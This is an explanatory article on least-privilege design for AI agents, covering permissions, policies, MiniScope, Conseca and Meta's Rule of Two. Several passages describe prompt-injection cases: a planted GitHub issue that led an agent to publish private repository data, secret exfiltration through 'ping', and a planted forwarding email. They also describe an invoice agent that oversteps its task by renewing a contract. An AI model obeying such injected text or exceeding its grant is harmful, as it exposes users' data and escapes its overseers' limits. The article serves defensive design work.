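# Least-privilege access to sensors, actuators and internal information in AI systems

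## What least privilege means for an AI system

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or user should hold only the permissions its job requires. It became established in the 1970s, when many people shared one computer. Designers now apply it to AI systems that read private data, drive machines and act on other people's computers. It covers what such a system can receive from outside, what it stores and passes around internally, and what it can change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists least privilege as Principle 1 in its guidance on autonomous agents and adds that an agent's scope should adjust to its current task.

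Designers limit an AI system's access for two broad reasons. A system with less access does less damage when it fails or comes under attack, and it has less to learn, search, process and check. But a designer may remove a sensor or permission that would have prevented an accident.

### Inputs, internal state and outputs

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Later editions call the effectors actuators. What the sensors deliver at one moment is a percept, and the agent's behaviour is a mapping from everything it has perceived so far to an action:

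f : P* → A

Here P is the set of possible percepts, P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts, and A is the set of actions. The program that implements this mapping receives one percept per call. It updates its memory with the percept, chooses an action based on that memory, records the action there, and returns it.

The description fits any machine if its terms are defined broadly. A sensor is any channel through which a system receives information, such as a camera, a database query, a web page or a user's message. An actuator is any channel through which the system changes something outside itself, such as a motor, a payment, a file write or a sent message. Internal information is whatever the system stores or passes between its parts, including memory, instructions, intermediate results, the code that evaluates its work, its model's parameters, and the credentials (passwords and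 keys) that prove its right of access.

| System | Sensors | Internal information | Actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Thermometer, dial | Target temperature | Heater switch |
| Delivery robot | Cameras, sonar, touch, laser range finders, spoken orders | Map, goals, experience of earlier trips | Wheels, limbs, grippers, speech, display |
| Language-model agent | User's messages; files, emails and web pages that it reads | Instructions, conversation so far, stored memories, credentials | Calls that write files, send messages, run code or spend money |

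The thermostat comes from *Agents*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on computational agents, which points out that what an agent controls is the command it sends to its actuators. That leaves room for a check between the command and its effect. The robot comes from *Prototypical Applications*, a section of the same textbook, where it carries parcels and coffee around a laboratory building. The building has a staircase that could be dangerous to the robot. The rooms need keys, which the robot can get from various sources, so which keys it should carry is a question of least privilege.

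An AI agent is an AI system that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model connected to tools, which are software functions the model can call, such as "read file" or "send email". In the cycle described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a host program shows the model the definitions of its tools and the model writes out a structured call. The host then executes the call and returns the result, which can influence the model's next step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical task in which an agent finds mentions of an event in recent emails, summarises what happened and saves the summary to a file. For this, the agent needs to search and read emails and write to local storage. A single tool can be both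 a sensor and an actuator. For example, a web request retrieves a page, but the address it requests can also carry data out.

In Russell and Norvig's textbook account, what is rational for an agent depends on its performance measure, its percepts so far, its knowledge of the environment and the actions open to it. Restricting access reduces the percepts, knowledge or actions available, so even an agent that decides perfectly may achieve less. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen from an airliner. He made no mistake, and a radar for falling doors would have made him more successful but no more rational.

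### Permissions, authority and policies

A permission is an allowed operation on a particular resource, such as reading the issues in one code repository. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that hosts code repositories. The user signs the assistant in with a broad access token, a string that stands in for a password. This token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools on that repository.

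Over-privilege means holding or using permissions beyond what the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite evidence of both. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. That figure probably overstates the excess somewhat, since a permission for a rare emergency also looks unused most of the time. In a test of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios, six of the agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in more than 30% of cases.

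A system's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen at a given moment, directly or through credentials and services within its reach. This can be much wider than its listed permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it ran "ping", a command that checks whether another machine responds, without asking. The computer first has to look up the other machine's name over the network, so an attacker could have the agent put a secret key in the name and collect it from the lookup. Permission to test a connection therefore gave the agent effective authority to send secrets to strangers.

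A policy is the set of explicit rules that define which permissions a system has and under what conditions. Suppose a user tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. The policy that Christodorescu and colleagues write for this task allows the agent to open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but not to access anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

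The enforcement point is the component outside the model that checks each request against the policy and allows or refuses it. A system can grant a permission as a capability token, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. ("Capability" here does not refer to a model's abilities.) A lease is a permission that ends automatically after a set time.

Prompt injection is text in a system's input that the model follows as an instruction although no authorised person gave it. Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example uses a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent had good reason to use the sensor that brought in the text. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented the attack, because the agent could not have read the private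 ones whatever the text said.

### The 1975 principle and the ones it depends on

The usual reference for least privilege is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial in which Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In one of their examples, an airline reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent, even though nobody suspects him of anything, so that a police request for it goes to the level of management that should decide.

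Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons for least privilege. It limits the damage that an accident or error can do. It also reduces the possible interactions among privileged programs to the minimum needed for correct operation, which makes unintended or improper uses of a privilege less likely. Finally, if someone suspects misuse of a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit. They compared the resulting restrictions to firewalls, with least privilege as the rationale for where to put them.

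Least privilege is one of eight design principles in the tutorial, and it achieves little without some of the others. Of these, the most important for AI systems is probably fail-safe defaults, now better known as deny by default, under which the system refuses every access unless a rule permits it. The tutorial argues that this makes mistakes easier to detect. If a designer forgets to permit something, a legitimate user is soon refused and complains. But if the designer instead lists what is forbidden and leaves something out, the access succeeds, and in normal use nobody notices.

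Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well, and they distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. For agents, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends the principle to every step of the agent's reasoning loop. This requires much more than checking tool calls, and a designer may reasonably choose to check less.

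Separation of privilege means that an action requires two keys held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to trigger the action. For example, an agent can draft a payment, but a person must release it.

The fourth companion principle is what they called psychological acceptability. Protection has to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly, and it has to match their own idea of what they want to protect. This matters a great deal for agents. Parkinson and colleagues expect that users who must approve each extension of an agent's access will tend to approve broad increases so that the work can go on. If a narrow policy leads users to do this, the agent ends up with broad access anyway.

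The other three principles concern the protection mechanism itself. It should be small enough to inspect line by line, its security should not depend on keeping its design secret, and users should share as little of it as possible.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their eight design principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble and calls for a careful review, which may well find that the trouble is unimportant or that the designer has dealt with it. On this reading, a second camera on a robot or a standing permission to call an emergency service needs a reason but is not automatically an error.

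### Why designers restrict access

The 1975 reasons concern error, misuse and auditing. Designers of AI systems have a longer list:

- Safety: a system that malfunctions can do no more harm than its actuators and permissions allow. A slow motor limits how hard a confused robot can hit somebody.
- Security: an attacker who takes over the system, with an injected instruction or a stolen credential, gains only what the system can reach.
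- Privacy: Saltzer and Schroeder defined privacy as the ability to decide whether, when and to whom personal information is released. A microphone that nobody installs records nothing to release.
- Cost and speed: each camera uses power and computation, and each tool description takes up room in a language model's input, even when the task needs neither.
- Easier learning: with fewer inputs and actions there are fewer combinations to explore before the system finds a good way to act.
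- Easier verification: a tester has fewer cases to cover. Russell and Norvig mention a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt and has only two actions, which are to accept the part or mark it as a reject.

A rough calculation shows the scale involved in the learning and verification arguments. If the sensors can tell |P| situations apart at each step, there are |P|^T possible histories of length T. Adding a yes/no sensor that varies independently of the rest doubles |P|, which multiplies the number of histories by 2^T, or 1,024 after ten steps. The number of possible action sequences grows in the same way. Five calls with a free choice among 40 tools each time give 40^5, or about 102 million, possible sequences, compared with 32 for two tools. Russell and Norvig similarly note that a table listing the right action for every history would need about 35^100 entries for chess alone.

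These numbers describe the worst case, and no practical system learns from such a table. Learning systems generalise from one situation to similar ones, and an informative sensor can make a task easier to learn because it directly shows what the system would otherwise have to infer. The calculation is therefore a good argument against irrelevant inputs but a weak one against relevant ones. The reasons on the list can also conflict. For example, a camera in a bathroom reduces privacy but makes it easier to notice that somebody has fallen.

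### What is different about a language-model agent

With ordinary software, people can work out what access a program needs before it runs. On Android, the platform's developers define a set of permissions, and an app's developer picks from the set and shows the user the choice. Because each app does a fixed set of things, an analyst can read its code and check, for example, whether a flashlight app needs the contact list.

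A language-model agent chooses its actions at run time, so nobody can tell from its code what access it will need. Christodorescu and colleagues write that there is no app or app developer, only a task in natural language that can change over time. The same model could carry out a vast number of different programs. The person who sets the task may have no security expertise, and the wording often leaves much unspecified. They observe that in practice an agent typically has access to all of its tools, whether or not the current task needs them.

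The GitLab example shows how quickly a correct policy goes out of date. After the comment on issue 745, the user asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent still has to read the page but no longer has to write on it. The operator can wipe the agent's context (the text the model is working from) and derive a new policy from the new request, which is secure but loses what the agent had learned. Or the operator can keep the context and adjust the policy, but then the system derives the policy from material that includes web page text anybody might have written. Researchers are developing methods that predict the minimum set from the task description, but none of them yet removes this difficulty.

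Least privilege also depends on whose permissions count. In the systems that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, a program ran for an identifiable user. Surapani and colleagues note that with agents, the user who makes the request, the model that chooses the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be separate. An agent can then use its own wide access to do something for a person who had no right to it, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. A valid credential proves little about whether that person delegated this action for this task, which is what matters here.

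Ordinary software also separates instructions from data more cleanly than an agent can. An agent has to take some direction from what it reads. For example, tool documentation should change an agent's behaviour, because the agent learns to use the tool by reading it. Blocking all such influence would stop prompt injection, but it would also prevent much useful work.

### Unable, or only told not to

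A designer who wants an agent to leave something alone can instruct it, train it, or remove its access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines the first two methods, both of which leave the agent with access to the more powerful tool. The instruction is a block of text telling the agent to prefer minimally privileged tools, to avoid elevated permissions unless they are necessary, and to retry at the same level before moving up. The training combines supervised fine-tuning on worked examples with reinforcement learning from rewards. It is aimed at getting the agent to tolerate temporary failures and treat a more powerful tool as a last resort.

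Another way to restrict an AI system is to remove its means of taking an action. The delivery robot in *Prototypical Applications* can only push doors, so no instruction, error or clever message can get it through a door that it would have to pull. Similarly, a software agent cannot access private repositories if its token does not cover them.

Christodorescu and colleagues call the guarantee from training conditional and statistical, meaning that it holds with a probability that depends on the inputs and the context. They imagine a probabilistic check that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests and leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would get through with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attackers should do better, because they can search systematically for inputs that work.

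The gap between restricting a model's access and instructing it is even wider for sensors. Even if a model obeys an order to ignore any instructions in a text, the text can still affect what it does. Withholding the text prevents this. Christodorescu and colleagues cite a tool description with misleading usage examples, which can bias the calls an agent writes even though the agent follows no planted instruction.

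Instruction and training still matter because they are the only means of shaping how an agent uses the permissions it needs, and every useful agent needs some that it could misuse. Software restrictions on an agent can also fail, because they depend on people. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an administrator can write a policy that is too permissive and that a developer can leave a bug in the component that checks requests. Either mistake can let the agent do things its designer believes it cannot.

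## Working out which permissions a task needs

A designer can work out what to allow in five steps: state the task and what ends it, list everything the agent can reach, mark each item as required, useful or unnecessary, narrow the items that remain, and list the combinations the agent must never hold. Starting from the task helps because a designer who starts from the available tools can think of a possible use for almost any of them. Suppose a user asks the coding assistant with the broad GitHub token to summarize the open issues in one repository, A.

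### The inventory for a simple task

A task description needs an end condition, because an agent can otherwise treat almost any helpful action as part of its job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

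For the coding assistant, it is enough to specify that it should summarise the issues open in repository A at the time of the request, and that the task ends when the user receives the summary. Replying to an issue, closing a duplicate and fixing a bug are then outside the task.

The second step is to list every input, output and internal store the system can reach, even those the task doesn't seem to need. The OpenAI guide suggests asking which data the agent can read or change, which credentials and outside destinations it can reach, which outcomes would be irreversible or hard to detect, and which low-trust inputs can influence its plans. The assistant's inputs are the user's request and the issues, code and build logs of every repository the user can open. Its outputs include comments, file changes, settings and pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a repository. Internally,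 it holds the token, the conversation and any memories from earlier sessions. Some of this access is easy to miss. Parkinson and colleagues warn that credentials inside a tool, or tokens kept by the tool's server, can let an agent do things that the component issuing its permissions never recorded.

Because each permission pairs an operation with a resource, an agent's reach is countable. If the user can open 50 repositories, a token that works with about 40 tools gives the assistant

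40 tools × 50 repositories = 2,000 pairs,

of which 16 × 50 = 800 can change something. The summary needs two read-only tools on one repository, which is 2 pairs. This count is only illustrative. The 50 repositories are an assumption, some tools do not act on a repository at all, and a pair that deletes a repository matters far more than one that reads its licence. Still, the arithmetic suggests where to begin. Removing 38 of the tools cuts the total by a factor of 20, while limiting the token to one repository cuts it by a factor of 50.

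The third step is to mark each item as required, useful or unnecessary. An item is required if the task fails without it, as this one would without the list of open issues and the text of each one. An item is useful if the task can be done without it but the result would be better with it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising one issue, finds that it depends on another, and decides to summarise both. The agent can already read the other issue if it is also in repository A, but if it is in a private repository, the better summary requires access to private data. The sensible default is to leave a useful item out until somebody can say what it improves and what risk it adds.

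The fourth step is to narrow what is left. Surapani and colleagues distinguish several levels at which a designer can do this: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the call may contain, how much of the result goes back to the model, and what a sub-agent (a second agent that takes on part of the task) may receive. For the assistant, this gives:

- Operation: list issues and read an issue, with no permission to write.
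- Target: repository A.
- Argument: issues whose status is "open".
- Data returned: the title, text and labels, without the reporters' contact details.
- Time: until the summary reaches the user.

Designers easily overlook the limit on returned data, because a read-only permission seems harmless. But as OpenAI points out, disclosure cannot always be undone.

### When the user asks for a fix

Suppose the user asks the assistant to fix repository A's failing build, the automated process that compiles and tests the code. The designer first has to decide what counts as fixed. The assistant needs permission to merge if the task ends when the repaired code is in the main version, but not if it ends when a proposed fix is ready for a person to review. OpenAI's guide uses the second definition in a similar case, where the coding agent can read the code, test a repair and submit it as a draft, but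 cannot release it to production.

| Within reach | Summarise the open issues | Fix the failing build |
|---|---|---|
| Issues in A | Required | Useful |
| Code in A | Unnecessary | Required |
| Build logs of A | Unnecessary | Required |
| Creating a branch (a separate working copy) in A and writing to it | Unnecessary | Required |
| Opening a pull request in A | Unnecessary | Required |
| Merging, deleting, changing settings | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
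| The other 49 repositories | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, unless the build depends on one |
| The token itself | Required by the host program, not by the model | Required by the host program, not by the model |

If each required operation is a separate tool, the grant is now about five pairs, three of which can change something. That is still far fewer than 2,000, but the grant is harder to narrow. A repository usually contains a file that defines its build. An agent that can edit this file can choose commands for the build service to run, possibly with the service's own credentials. Permission to write any file in A may therefore let the agent do much more than its name suggests.

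In the OpenAI example, the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved dependency (a package the code relies on) and disable a security test. The guide recommends dependency and repository rules that block such changes whatever the agent decides. But a build can fail because a dependency is out of date or the build file contains an error. The agent then has to stop and ask, which the designer should expect fairly often.

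The agent also does not need all its permissions from the start. In an example that Parkinson and colleagues simulated, the agent reads the code for six minutes to find the fault and only then asks for write access. It gives up both permissions six minutes later, after pushing the fix. If it had asked at the start for 20 minutes of read and write access, it would have held write access more than three times as long. They chose these numbers to illustrate their proposal and did not measure them.

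### Combinations that must never be held together

The fifth step deals with permissions that are acceptable separately but dangerous together. The standard example is an attack on GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, demonstrated the attack in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). Its researchers set up a public repository and several private ones under a single account, then connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, through the server. They then posted an issue with hidden instructions to the public repository, as any stranger could.

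In the demonstration, the user asked the agent only to look at the open issues. The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public repository. The leaked details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching.

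The company demonstrated the attack on its own repositories, which proves that the attack was possible but does not show how often it happens. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also explains that the attack did not exploit a bug in the server. Every tool worked as intended, and the agent could read the private repositories because it used the user's account.

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison's commentary on the attack, attributes it to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a means of sending data out. Here the private repositories held the data, the planted issue contained the instructions, and the pull request sent the data out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped the attack.

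Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties in the same session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the designer has to find another reliable check. Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it includes any change of state, so the rule also covers an injected instruction to delete something, even though no data leaves the system.

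Meta describes three options for limiting an assistant that manages a user's email. It could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes its exposure to untrusted input. It could run in a test environment without real data, which removes its access to private information. Or it could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which removes most of its ability to communicate externally on its own. The third option is probably the only attractive one, since people want help with mail from strangers and with their real inbox.

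The rule allows the coding assistant to produce the issue summary. The agent reads text that strangers wrote, but its narrowed grant gives it no access to private data and no way to publish anything. Fixing the build in a public repository involves both untrusted text and a way to send information out, so the agent must have no access to private repositories for the whole session.

A build fix in a private repository is a less clear case. The agent reads private code and writes to the repository, and the build log may contain text from outside packages. By Meta's definition the agent has all three properties, so a person has to approve the result, for example by reviewing the pull request before merging it. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, only writing to a public repository counts as an outward channel, so the same fix could go ahead without supervision. Their labels stop an attacker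 from publishing the code, while Meta's also address sabotage of the code. A designer needs to decide which of these threats the rule is meant to address before writing it.

Combinations also build up over time. Once an agent has read a private file, the text stays in its context even if it loses access to the file. Parkinson and colleagues therefore attach each property to the session until somebody discards the context. In their simulation, an injected agent reads eight private repositories and then loses access to all of them, but the system still blocks its later request to open a public pull request. As a result, some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, needs an exception from the owner. Meta is slightly more permissive and lets an agent change configuration within a session if the change breaks the attack path. For example, an agent can search the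 web and then lose its means of communication before it opens internal systems.

Invariant Labs recommends a simpler rule of one repository per session. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but it would not help with a private repository where a company copies in its customers' bug reports, because that repository contains both secrets and text from outsiders. The Rule of Two also has gaps. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, an agent with trusted inputs and full access to production systems satisfies the rule but can still delete a database.

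### Expert analysis and logs of past use

The inventory so far depended on somebody's judgement about what the task requires. In expert analysis, a person who knows both the task and the service goes through the steps by hand. Such judgements can be consistent. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) cites the validation of FORTIS, a benchmark for over-privilege in agents, in which annotators agreed on 193 of 200 sampled labels. Most disagreements were about whether one broad tool or several narrow ones granted less access. Agreement is likely to be lower on real services, because the benchmark's designers made sure every task had a single right answer. The bigger problem is that there are too few experts. An expert can define the permissions of an invoice agent once, but cannot do it for every request that a personal assistant receives.

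Working from logs of past use takes less effort. An administrator gives the agent broad access for a while, records what it uses and removes the rest. Parkinson and colleagues propose a version that can also add permissions. If an agent has needed the same extra permission in at least θ of its last n tasks, an audit recommends making it permanent. If the agent has not used a permanent permission during a review period, the audit recommends removing it. The owner decides in both cases, since an agent may often need a permission that it cannot safely hold all the time. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested this, and they leave the choice of θ and n to future work that would replay recorded logs.

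Logs often miss permissions that are rarely needed. If one task in 100 requires a certain permission, a log of 50 independent tasks has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of containing no use of it. Permission to undo a failed software release is likely to be missed this way, so the agent may lack it when a release fails.

Logs can also make a policy too broad, because they record what an agent used and not what it needed. If the agent habitually picks a more powerful tool than necessary, or follows an injected instruction during the trial period, the log will include access that the task didn't need. Combining logs with another method can help. CSAgent, the system in *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025), generates its policies automatically and refines them using feedback from the running agent. Its developers say they still need an automated tool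 to test how complete the policies are across more actions and attacks.

### Deriving permissions from a service's own scopes

Many online services already group their operations. For example, when a user connects an application to a Google account, the application requests one or more scopes, each of which allows a fixed set of operations, called methods. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scopes to calculate the smallest grant that an agent's plan needs.

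The first step is to build a hierarchy of scopes from the service's documentation. If scope s₂ allows every method that s₁ allows, then s₁ goes below s₂ as the narrower permission. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, a scope whose name suggests read access to all events allows fewer methods than the scopes for reading only public events or only the user's own.

A program might then simply take the narrowest scope for each call in the plan, but this can produce too much. Suppose that a scope with 3 methods and a scope with 5 both allow the first call, and that only the larger one allows the second. Choosing call by call gives the agent both scopes, although the larger one alone would do. The problem is common, since 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods are available through more than one path in the hierarchy. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an optimisation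 problem. Each scope v gets a variable x_v, which is 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 if it does not, and the solver has to

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v, such that for every call in the plan at least one chosen scope allows it.

The solver weights each scope by the number of methods it allows. In the small example, it picks the larger scope, with a weight of 5, instead of both scopes, with a total weight of 8. If the agent already holds some scopes, the solver keeps them and searches for the addition with the lowest total weight.

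Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom, which offer between 32 and 247 methods each. No public collection of real user requests was available, so they had a language model invent the requests. They then gave five other models the same plans and the list of scopes, and asked for the least-privilege set. The three proprietary models (GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases, and the two open models did so in 20–34%. Most of the proprietary models' errors granted too much access. On average, GPT 5's choices allowed 3–12% more methods than the solver's, depending on the type of task. In tasks that spanned several services, the choices of the open model Qwen3-30B allowed more than twice as many methods as the solver's.

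The solver and the checks added 1–6% to the running time. Asking a model about tasks that spanned several services took an extra 50,000 tokens (units of text) per request, or about 6 cents, because the prompt had to include the full list of methods and scopes.

They also applied the solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more access than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when it needed only 32. The extra methods let it modify and delete emails, although the interface advertised only reading. This is perhaps the paper's most useful result, because it concerns real products and anyone can repeat the check from public documentation.

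One weakness of the method is that it calculates the minimum permissions for the agent's plan, which comes from a model that an attacker may have influenced. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to reply to an email, but the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The solver correctly calculates that the new plan requires full access to the mailbox. The user then has to notice that full access is an odd request for a reply.

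The method also can't restrict access more narrowly than the service's scopes allow. A scope for sending Slack messages usually covers everyone in the workspace. For the coding assistant, a hierarchy of methods could reduce 40 tools to 2, but unless GitHub's scopes also specify the repository, the agent can still read issues in all 50 repositories. It would then have access to 100 tool-repository pairs when it needs only 2.

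The third weakness is that a task may have no single smallest grant. Xu calls one grant smaller than another only if it allows a strict subset of the other's operations, so a task can have several minimal grants, none of which contains another. Xu found this for 29.8–33.3% of tasks in the permission tables for Microsoft Graph, which covers Microsoft's online services, depending on the type of authorisation, and for 3.2% of tasks in those for Google's services. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so deployed agents may encounter such cases more or less often.

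In one of the Google cases, the task is to read information about a project in BigQuery, a database service, and either of two grants is sufficient. One covers 286 methods, 144 of which change something, and the other covers 565 methods, only 61 of which do. The first is better if grants are compared by their number of methods, but a designer who worries mainly about damage would choose the second. So some of the model choices that Zhu and colleagues counted as errors may be reasonable if the aim is to limit damage.

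Newer models do well when they are given the options. Xu asked six frontier models to choose from lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones, and they picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant, which seems right, since the choice depends on which harm that person would rather risk.

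### Letting a model write the policy

Scopes do not limit who receives an email or what it is for. Conseca, the system presented in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), uses a language model to write a new policy for each request, including limits on tool arguments. The model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and a limited amount of trusted context, such as email addresses and the names of files and folders, but never the text of emails or files. An ordinary program then checks each action against the policy, so an injected instruction cannot change the policy even if it misleads the agent.

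For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what arguments it may pass, and why. Suppose the user Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy allows the agent to send an email if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at her company and the subject contains the word "urgent". It does not allow the agent to delete anything, with the stated reason that the task involves no deletion.

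Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca by having an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro do 20 tasks with files and emails on a Linux computer, five times each. They compared Conseca with no policy and with two fixed policies.

| Policy | Tasks completed (average of 20) | Denied inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 | Yes |
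| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

One test of Conseca checked for inappropriate actions using a planted email from an employee that asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

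The agent therefore completed 12 tasks with Conseca instead of 14, and Conseca blocked an attack that the permissive policy allowed. The evidence is thin, though, because the test used 20 tasks written by the researchers, one planted email, and a model that is now old. An attacker who knew about the system would also target the policy model, which this attack did not do.

A policy written this way can be too narrow or too broad. Conseca sometimes refused a step that was not strictly necessary but that the agent relied on, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it. It also cannot predict actions that depend on data it was not given. More trusted context would help. For instance, if the policy model has the addresses of Alice's team, it can limit the agent to those instead of allowing the whole company. But every additional source gives an attacker another possible way to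 attack the system. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction.

Attackers can also influence permissions through the user's request. Conseca treats everything the user types as trusted, but Zhu and colleagues observe that users may include text from web pages and other untrusted sources in their prompts. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt can include a request for broader permissions than the user intended. The system would then enforce the wrong policy, even if it worked correctly. A limit that people set beforehand can contain this error. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a design in which the agent's role sets the maximum permissions, a classifier narrows them for the task, and a separate list forbids certain combinations.

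### Whether an agent's needs can be known in advance

Nobody can know which permissions a general-purpose agent needs before it has a task. This is a strong argument against giving it one fixed set, which would be far too large for any single task.

The usual reply is to set permissions for each task, when much more is known. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes this approach for coding agents. The host program uses a prediction of what the task requires to set an upper limit on permissions before any repository text or tool output is available, so an instruction planted in an issue arrives too late to raise the limit. Sub-agents can receive only permissions within that limit.

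The reply works completely for the issue summary, because the request names the repository and the operation. It works only partly for the build fix, because until someone reads the log, the fault could be in the code, the build file or a second repository that the build depends on. The designer can still set an outer limit, such as reading and proposing changes in repository A, and let the agent start by reading. If the log points to a second repository, the agent asks for read access to it.

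An agent that takes the narrowest sufficient permission at each step can still end up with more than it would have needed with a good plan. This was rare in Xu's test of 23,448 artificial workflows, each with two to eight operations within one Google service. Choosing step by step led to the minimum for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. Google's scopes are unusually fine-grained, so the result may not carry over to other services.

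Requests like "carry out the tasks in my manager's email" are the hardest. The email defines the task, but the policy model must not read it, so a policy written beforehand will either block some of the work or allow nearly everything. Conseca allowed the planted email's forwarding request under an instruction like this, which is hard to call wrong, since the user had asked for it. For these tasks, the designer has to rely on the list of forbidden combinations and on a person who approves each new permission after reading the email.

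## Choosing which sensors and inputs to allow

Removing an actuator makes a system safer because the system can no longer do harm with it, but the case for removing an input is less obvious. Decision theorists have proved that information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off on average if obtaining it uses no resources, which seems to imply that a designer should allow every such input.

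### Why free information should never hurt

The best-known proof comes from a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, although Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Suppose a decision-maker has to choose an action a, and u(a) measures how good the result will be. Before choosing, it can observe an input x at no cost. Then

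max_a E[u(a)] ≤ E[max_a E[u(a) | x]]

where E is an average over everything the decision-maker is unsure about. On the left, it picks the action that is best on average without looking. On the right, it looks first and picks the best action given what it saw, and the outer E averages over everything it might have seen.

For example, a delivery robot can take a short corridor or a long one. The short corridor takes 2 minutes when it is clear and 10 minutes when a trolley blocks it, which happens half the time. The long one always takes 5 minutes. Without a camera, the short corridor averages 6 minutes, so the robot should take the long one. With a camera that shows the trolley, the robot can take the short corridor only when it is clear, which cuts the average to 3.5 minutes. A camera pointed at the ceiling would leave the average at 5 minutes.

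Whatever the robot sees, it can still do what it would have done without looking, so the best action given x is at least as good as that one. Averaging over all values of x proves the inequality, because the robot's updated probabilities average to the ones it started with. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) derives this averaging step in full. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for an agent that uses only parts of its history, and calls it a simple case of a theorem by David Blackwell. Blackwell showed that if one source of information is a blurred version of another, no ideal decision-maker does better with the blurred one, whatever its task.

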